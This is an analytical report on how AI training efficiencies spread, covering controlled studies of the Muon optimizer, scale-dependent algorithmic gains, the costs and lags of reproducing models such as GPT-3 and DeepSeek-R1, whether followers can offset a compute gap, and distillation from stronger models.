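The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the first large-scale test of Muon on 24 February 2025, four months after the record. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the optimizer needed two changes to work well in large runs. They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and they rescaled the updates. Muon's update for a matrix with m rows and n columns is nearly orthogonal, so its entries have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n). Without rescaling, the parameters of a large matrix would therefore move more slowly than those of a small one. Moonshot multiplied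 each update by 0.2 × √max(m, n), which makes it about as large as an AdamW update whatever the shape of the matrix.

With these changes, Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times as much as a speedrun entry. Moonshot released the model and its version of the optimizer, so other developers did not have to pay for their own large-scale test.

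Later in 2025, Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 was out by September, so Muon took at most 11 months to go from a volunteer's record to one of the largest open-weight models. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, used Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025 and again for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. *MeqMuon* gives DeepSeek's rescaling factor as 0.18, which is very close to Moonshot's 0.2, so DeepSeek probably started from the published recipe.

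All of these adopters are Chinese companies that release their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how they train their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether they use Muon, had already found something similar or have something better. The adopters' choice shows only that they expected a benefit, and measuring it takes a controlled comparison.

### How much compute Muon saves

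Moonshot trained a series of models with Muon and another with AdamW, and fitted a curve of loss against compute to each. According to the chart in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Muon needed 51.9% of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same loss, a 1.9-fold gain. *Muon* found a similar figure, 48% to 52%, and the advantage grew slightly with model size.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, got a much smaller figure. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 DeepMind study found to be the best use of a fixed compute budget. They measured each optimizer's advantage as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the optimizer used.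 Muon's advantage was at most 1.4-fold for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW and Muon also had nearly the same average scores on ten benchmarks (67.15 and 66.98). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines. An optimizer's most important setting is its learning rate, which determines how big each step is. Many researchers had compared their new optimizers with AdamW at the learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. Raising that setting alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed even if it was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

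Small errors in tuning matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute about 1/α times as large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that α can be as low as 0.05, so a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in compute. At that α, a 1.4-fold advantage and a 1.1-fold advantage differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

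To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change helped. This would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings for that size from the smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW, but not for Muon.

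Qiu and colleagues argue that Muon's advantage appears to shrink because of how these settings are scaled. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, then adjusted the settings for larger models by rules they had partly derived from theory. They set the learning rate according to each matrix's shape and made weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled both of Muon's settings in the way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size, close to what Wen and colleagues had found.

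That may explain much of the disagreement. As their models grew, Wen and colleagues retuned four of AdamW's settings, including weight decay, but only Muon's learning rate, because its other settings had seemed to make little difference in small models. The two studies also used different amounts of text. Qiu and colleagues trained at the Chinchilla ratio, while the 1.1-fold figure comes from models trained at eight times that ratio.

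| Comparison | Muon's advantage over AdamW | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.9× | Matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's |
| *Muon* | 1.9× to 2.1× | Carried AdamW's settings over to Muon |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.4× falling to 1.1× | Tuned each optimizer, then extrapolated to the largest size |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4× at every size | Tuned each optimizer at the smallest size, then scaled by rule |

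The two studies that tuned each optimizer separately both found that Muon's advantage was 1.4-fold or less, so Moonshot's twofold figure is probably too high. The speedrun's figures, 1.26-fold for the record and 1.35-fold according to PyTorch, are close to those studies' results at a similar model size. This gives some support to Jordan's view of new optimizers, as quoted by the speedrun contributor varunneal: "I only trust speedruns." Contestants have a reason to tune the old method better if that can win, which keeps baselines strong. When Muon set its record, though, only two earlier entries had modified the AdamW script.

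These estimates imply diffusion times that differ by months. If training costs otherwise fall threefold a year, a 1.9-fold saving shortens a follower's wait by about seven months, a 1.4-fold saving by just under four, and a 1.1-fold saving by about one. If costs otherwise fall tenfold a year, each saving shortens the wait by about half as much.

### Muon in larger runs and after fine-tuning

None of the studies that tuned each optimizer went beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia tested mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, at about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models. The larger model's benchmark average was higher with Muon than with AdamW in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The team transferred learning rates between optimizers instead of tuning each one, and did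 not convert the results into a compute saving. Their results therefore show that Muon works at this scale, but not how large the gain is.

Nvidia's clearest result is that Muon kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. A batch is the text the program processes before each update. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish it sooner, which most benefits companies with very large clusters. The speedrun could not have revealed this advantage because it uses a single machine with eight chips.

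Large clusters also create a problem that did not arise in the race. Developers usually split an optimizer's work by giving each chip an arbitrary slice of the parameters. This works for AdamW, but Muon needs whole matrices, so Nvidia wrote and published software that assigns complete layers to each chip. Without such work, the extra time per step can cancel Muon's gain. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the two optimizers on a different family of generative models, with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. At all four sizes tested, Muon was ahead after any given number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time because its steps were quicker.

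A more basic doubt is whether a lower pretraining loss still helps after fine-tuning, which developers do to every model they release. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining text, models trained with AdamW end up better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. The larger the model, the less text per parameter it takes for AdamW to overtake Muon. If that trend continues, Muon's advantage would disappear in the kind of run that frontier developers do. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all fine-tuned Muon-trained models and then chosen Muon again or copied the choice, which is some evidence against a large penalty. But none has published a comparison with an AdamW version of the same model.

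*NorMuon* (2025) tested a refinement of Muon on the speedrun's own script. Ordinary Muon needed 6% more steps than the refined version at 124 million parameters and 15% more at 350 million. The gain grew with size, but two small models are too few to show a trend.

### Gains that grow with scale

Muon's advantage over AdamW seems to stay constant or shrink as training runs get larger, but some other methods save more compute the larger the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines which methods do this, starting from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

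In their first set of experiments, the researchers took a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components were the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the method for tracking token positions and two others. The researchers measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss after each replacement. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM, the architecture that Transformers replaced, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would overestimate this as 21.7-fold, because some of the improvements overlap. The speedrun avoids this error because each record builds on the last.

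The second set of experiments measured how the gains change with size, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. If the avoidable part of the loss falls with training compute C as C^(−α) under an old method and C^(−α′) under a new one, the new method's saving is proportional to C^(1−α/α′). The saving is therefore the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and keeps growing with scale if the new method's exponent is larger.

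Modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent as versions without the main improvements since 2017, but Transformers and LSTMs had different exponents. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to Transformers.

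A second gain of this kind came from rebalancing model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the results diverge as runs get larger. At the 2023 budget, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

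These two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other changes in the reconstruction contributed a combined factor of 2.6. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

The large figures are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from models far smaller than even the speedrun's. They also depend heavily on the exponent for LSTMs, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale. When the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their exact share is therefore uncertain, but the finding that a few gains grow with scale while many don't seems solid.

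A race at a fixed small size is poorly suited to finding improvements that help more as models grow. If the speedrun had existed in 2017, with models as small as those in these experiments, it would have recorded the Transformer as a single-digit or low double-digit improvement, and the rebalancing of model size and training data as almost no improvement. It could even reject a method that hurts small models but helps large ones.

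Hans Gundlach, who led these experiments, has also looked for scale-dependent gains in the speedrun and found no clear example. In a comparison of training curves, the speedrun's methods produced similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger for the small model. Most of the progress on the race's separate track for a 350-million-parameter model also came from methods that entrants had developed on the 124-million-parameter model. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster, the part most likely to depend on particular hardware, contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

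This is encouraging for using the methods in somewhat larger models. But if the training text grows in proportion to the model, going from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters multiplies the compute by about 150. That increase covers roughly two of the eight orders of magnitude between a speedrun entry and a frontier run.

### What released models show

Released models offer evidence at full scale, at the price of much less control. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then split each score into four parts, for the model's compute, its release period, its developer and whatever remained:

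ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is model i's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and cᵢ is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rises more evenly with compute than the score does. The term δₜ captures progress shared by all developers in period t, νⱼ is developer j's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce" of the title), and εᵢ covers everything specific to the model.

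The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The estimate for δ in the last period, relative to the first, is 0.692. Dividing by β converts this into a compute ratio of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, so a developer in the last period needed 7.5 times less compute than one in the first to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, near the lower of the two rates used above.

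Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between these two models, which added 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the developers added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

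OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. The dataset uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks high next to other estimates of the largest runs. If the true number were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall by 0.8, to 2.1, which is still three times that of shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute remained the main factor.

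Efficiency matters far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of at least 15% fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to the fall. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently excludes the larger model's training. Part of the 50-fold fall therefore reflects distillation, and a developer without a larger model to start from would need more compute.

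The 7.5-fold figure is also less precise than it looks. Almost all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Among the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply only a 2.2-fold gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models, so the data contain less independent information than 809 unrelated models would.

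The regression can't identify individual methods, so it can't show what the races contributed. Any race result that spread widely would be a small part of the shared term, which covers every published improvement in architecture, optimizers and data. Even that whole term was modest next to the growth in compute at the frontier, so one optimizer with a 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain can hardly have changed who leads.

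The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly all leading models now do this, so the 80% to 90% figure applies to an earlier generation of models.

### Which race results help at the frontier

A race result is most likely to help in a frontier run if it improves how a model learns in general, as Muon, better normalisation and better position tracking do. The saving then stays roughly constant or shrinks slowly as models grow, for both the leader and followers. The result still needs further work before it can be used at scale. Moonshot had to fix Muon before it worked in large models, and Nvidia had to rebuild the software around it. A follower benefits fully only if somebody with a large budget does this work and publishes it, as both companies did.

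Some results exploit the race's own conditions, and outside the race they help only well below the frontier, if at all. Examples are hand-tuned final steps and parameter counts chosen to suit eight particular chips. The n-gram hints behind the sixfold record of October 2026 may also belong here. Jordan has said some of the speedrun's innovations probably won't scale. Such methods can still help someone who trains small models for a narrow purpose.

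The speedrun does not test much of what current training involves. Its runs last seconds or minutes, so they cannot show whether a method stays stable for weeks on thousands of chips. Its rules also exclude better data and reinforcement learning. The dataset project DCLM claims a tenfold efficiency gain from better selection of web text. An estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* equates the shift to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. This gain from reasoning models is larger than any that controlled studies have found for Muon, and followers had to learn how to achieve it from sources other than the speedrun.

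## How long it takes and what it costs to reproduce a known result

Reproducing a result should cost less than achieving it the first time. Economists have measured how much copying saves in other industries, and their results are a useful starting point.

### Imitation in other industries

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of the time and cost of imitation in 1981. They asked major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States about 48 new products that competitors could legally copy. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that 34 of the products already had imitators. The innovating firms estimated the time and cost of copying the other 14.

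Imitation cost in this study covers everything from applied research to building a factory and starting to market the product. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the product's launch. On average, copying cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original.

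An imitator knows that the product works, so it can skip many designs that would have failed. It still has to build its own version, and some of the necessary knowledge isn't visible in the product. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because competitors lacked the innovator's experience with related products. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%, and competitors still copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

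Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that imitators' savings also depended on the share of the innovator's spending that had gone into research. In AI that share is large, so a follower who could skip all the exploration would pay far less than 65% of the innovator's cost. Imitation time is a less direct guide to diffusion because it leaves out the wait before the imitator starts work.

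### Reproductions since 2019

In four well-documented AI cases, reproducing a known result took between four months and two years. The last row of the table shows how cheap one of these reproductions later became.

| Original | Reproduction | Time between | Compute for the reproduction | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 (Brown University, August 2019) | 6 months | About $50,000 | Little: similar prediction error on most test texts |
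| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | 23 months | $1.7 million for the final run, $6 million in all | None: about equally good |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, December 2020) | RoseTTAFold (university researchers, July 2021) | 7 months | About 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Accuracy score of 80.3 against 90.2 |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $5.9 million with its base model | Level in mathematics, well behind in factual recall |
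| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | nanochat (March 2026) | 7 years | $48 | None on the CORE tests |

OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling then rebuilt it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe adapting the code of Grover, another published model, and keeping most of its settings. They didn't know exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training text, and they couldn't reach the GPT-2 researchers.

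The students' run used about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Karpathy's $43,000 estimate for the original. Training had not become noticeably cheaper in six months, so their savings came from not having to do OpenAI's research. Over longer periods, cheaper training matters much more. By May 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20 (Willison, 2024). By March 2026, *nanochat* could be used to train a model in two hours, for $48, that beat the full-size GPT-2 on CORE.

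GPT-3 was much harder to reproduce. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, counts a model as a replication if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, in seven months, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's, after 23 months. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also tried, but only reached 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

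Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle and expertise the second, though each can partly replace the other. With about $10 million for compute, a team would need about four people who together had two years' experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. With $2 million, a team could afford almost no failed runs, and only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to succeed on that budget.

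The leading laboratories had enough of both. In Cottier's view, DeepMind and Google were held back by not realising how useful such a model would be. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have needed about six months to find them independently, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Meta's project took only about 78 days, so most of the 23 months passed before it began.

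Meta's total compute cost was about an eighth of OpenAI's, $6 million against $49 million. That saving is far larger than Mansfield's average, but skipping dead ends explains little of it. OpenAI's total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, cost about 4.1 times as much as its final run, and Meta's cost about 3.5 times as much. Meta's final run cost a seventh as much as OpenAI's, largely because Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. These are rough estimates, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million for OpenAI's total, so the difference between the 4.1 and 3.5 ratios may not be real.

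The academics behind RoseTTAFold had much less information. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and roughly how its parts fitted together, but not its exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, which it puts at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This AlphaFold 2 figure is well above the 10²⁰ that Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold. RoseTTAFold was clearly less accurate, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute. Knowing that a result is possible evidently helps a follower come close to matching it, but the missing details can still make a large difference.

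### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, without publishing the training method. DeepSeek found one that worked and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The program gives the model a mathematics or programming problem and collects 16 answers. A simple checker rewards each answer for being correct and for having the right format. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

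Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are over all 16 answers. If four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, each good answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step.

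DeepSeek applied this to its existing base model, V3-Base, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 with further rounds of training on examples and rewards.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. It was slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5% against 75.7%, and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, with 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the test conditions may have differed. The pattern still makes sense, because this kind of training improves how a model uses information it has already learned but adds few new facts.

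The true lag is hard to determine. In December, DeepSeek was already using a model from the R1 series to help train the chat version of V3, so it had a working reasoning model some time before it released R1. OpenAI had presumably also finished o1 before announcing it. Epoch AI relays a second-hand report that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

DeepSeek published its training method with R1 in January 2025, and others began trying to reproduce it the same month. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites two such projects. Open R1, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the training process in public. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples. Projects of this size can reproduce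 the method, but not the performance of R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Most developers who wanted to match GPT-3 needed a training run larger than any they had done before, whereas DeepSeek matched o1 with a comparatively small amount of extra training on a base model it already had. Capabilities that can be added to an existing model in this way can probably spread within months, although two cases are weak evidence and o1 also got more attention from competitors than GPT-3 did at first.

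### What DeepSeek's published costs include

DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* cited this alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The implied gap of more than 300-fold compares the last stage of one model's training with the whole training of others. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

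The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took the other 5,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists another 2.78 million hours, or $5.57 million, for the base model. This brings the total to $5.86 million, of which the reasoning stages make up 5%.

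DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for all of V3's training is credible, although some people doubted that V3 could have been so cheap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on a suitable amount of text would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. However, the reported figure covers only the final run and leaves out most of what a company must spend to reach that point.

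DeepSeek states that its $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of its research compute, as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be $24 million to $56 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published its own share. The $294,000 figure for R1 also excludes preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

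The cost figures also exclude salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, more than the final training runs of both models combined.

The rental price also applies only if a developer can get the chips. V3's main training stage used 2,048 linked H800s for nearly two months, and a company that buys such a cluster pays for years of use in advance. For Chinese companies, export controls can be a bigger obstacle than price. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

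V3 was not expensive by the standards of the time, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours. But a company with $6 million and no base model, staff or chips could not have produced R1.

### Fully open projects and borrowed models

Some developers now publish their training data and code along with the weights, which makes reproduction much easier. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does this with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the elapsed time for the 32-billion-parameter model rather than a single dollar figure, because such figures leave out too much. Even the elapsed time mostly reflects applying a finished recipe and excludes the time spent on research ideas.

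The Olmo team had to run several experiments to find settings for reinforcement learning, because there is less theory for choosing them than in pretraining. In another stage, testing a range of learning rates should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Repeated testing between stages used additional compute. A team with the complete recipe for one model would still have to do much of this work to apply it to a different model.

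*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists chip-hours for several models. At $2 an hour, they show how much depends on where a developer starts:

| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | From scratch | 6 million | $12 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | From scratch | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | MiniMax's own earlier model | 258,000 | $520,000 |
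| Llama-SEA-LION 70B | Meta's Llama 3 | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B | Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |

Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, and the larger of the SEA-LION models, which adapts Llama for Southeast Asian languages, both have 70 billion parameters, but Apertus took almost 80 times as many chip-hours to build. The comparison gives an idea of how much compute a team can save by starting from an existing base model, though it doesn't measure efficiency, because the chips differ somewhat and the two projects had different aims. That saving is far larger than any gain from a new optimizer.

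MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning cost somewhat more than R1's, but a small fraction of what a large pretraining run costs. Two companies have added reasoning for well under $1 million in final-run compute, once they had a suitable base model.

### Whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold compute gap

A follower who reproduces an old result may still fall further behind, because the leader keeps improving. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

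Epoch AI's central point is that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a method multiplies effective compute by g_L for the leader and by g_F for the follower, a tenfold gap becomes

10 × g_L / g_F.

If the leader and the follower both use Muon and each gains 1.4-fold, the gap between them stays tenfold. If only the follower used it, the gap would shrink to 7.1-fold. A method that works better in large runs, giving the leader a sixfold gain and the follower a threefold one, would widen the gap to 20-fold. To close the gap, the follower would need gains ten times as large as the leader's.

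Epoch AI sees little reason to expect followers to catch up through their own inventions. Leaders have more compute to test whether a method works at scale, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Followers have some advantages, though. A shortage of chips pushes them to look for savings, and DeepSeek found several. Leaders may also be more cautious, since a failed experiment costs more when runs are larger.

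Copying helps followers more than leaders, but leaders also learn from followers. Leading laboratories read the academic literature and can study every open model, and researchers move between small and large laboratories. A follower who learned a leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would use that time to improve. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. It thinks training on stronger models' outputs helps followers more than copying methods does, but guesses that this isn't enough either.

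Followers may be able to match a leader with less compute because they can skip some of the exploration. Suppose a leader has 100 units of research compute and a follower has 10. If the leader uses 10% for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs get 10 units. A follower that could skip every failed experiment could use all 10 of its units for final runs and match the leader. Followers also know which results are worth pursuing, and after a breakthrough many of them concentrate on the same goal.

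There is some evidence that a follower can match an earlier model with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and makes a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, so R1 may have matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's V3 had a similar compute advantage over Meta's Llama. But neither result shows that a follower can do this repeatedly or across all tasks. R1 was far behind o1 in factual recall, and Meta was not the most efficient of the large developers.

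Real followers also can't skip most of the exploration. If the follower in the example devoted the same share to final runs as Z.ai or MiniMax, it would put 1.2 or 2.3 units into them, and the gap would be 8.3-fold or 4.3-fold, respectively. When leaders publish less, followers have to do more of the exploration themselves.

This evidence seems to support Epoch AI's conclusion that compute-poor developers probably can't keep up at the frontier. That conclusion matters less for the spread of a fixed capability. By the formula in the first section, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money can afford to reproduce the leader's result after roughly one to two years, though the leader will have moved on by then. The wait is shorter if the follower can skip some of the exploration.

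### How much races save a follower

OPT-175B and RoseTTAFold came out before the NanoGPT speedrun began, and DeepSeek released R1 only eight months after the speedrun's start. These cases therefore don't test whether a race speeds up reproduction, though they suggest which obstacles a race could reduce.

Cottier ranks open-source tools for large-scale training as the third most important factor that helped others build GPT-3-like models, after publicity about GPT-3 and sponsored compute. EleutherAI and Meta both relied on such tools. Races produce similar tested code, though for much smaller runs. *nanochat* borrows many ideas and some code from the speedrun, but *nanochat*'s latest large improvement, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from switching to a better training text, a change the speedrun's rules don't allow.

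Races also teach people how to train language models, which could reduce the shortage of expertise, Cottier's second obstacle. But the experience is only partly relevant, because Cottier's estimate of four people assumes they have trained models with at least a billion parameters, and speedrun entrants work with much smaller ones.

A race also saves followers some of the search for good methods, but this saving is small for a large developer because the search was cheap. METR estimates the speedrun's human work at $250,000. If a developer training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could add that money to its $5.6 million final run, the run would be about 4.5% larger. With costs falling threefold a year, the developer would reach a given result about two weeks sooner. A method that works at scale saves more time (one to four months for Muon), but the leader can use it too.

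Small teams could not afford the same search. It would have cost the two students at Brown five times as much as their whole training run. Races therefore probably save the most money, relative to their budgets, for people who are far from being able to train a near-frontier model.

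## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower can avoid much of the work of reproducing a capability by training its own model on the answers of one that already has it, a method called distillation. Large developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission on a very large scale.

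### From prompts to a trained student

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. A developer first assembles prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo 3 models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical set has about a million prompts. He finds that prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially if each one needs a matching environment for later reinforcement learning, such as files and tests for a programming task.

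The teacher then answers the prompts. A student learns more from a reasoning model's reasoning trace than from the answer alone, because the trace contains the intermediate steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide or summarise the traces, partly to make distillation harder.

Next, the developer filters the answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works. Many developers collect several answers to each prompt and keep only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling.

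Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student to predict each next token of the remaining text, as in pretraining. The student also picks up the teacher's habits, which is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude, as Lambert explains.

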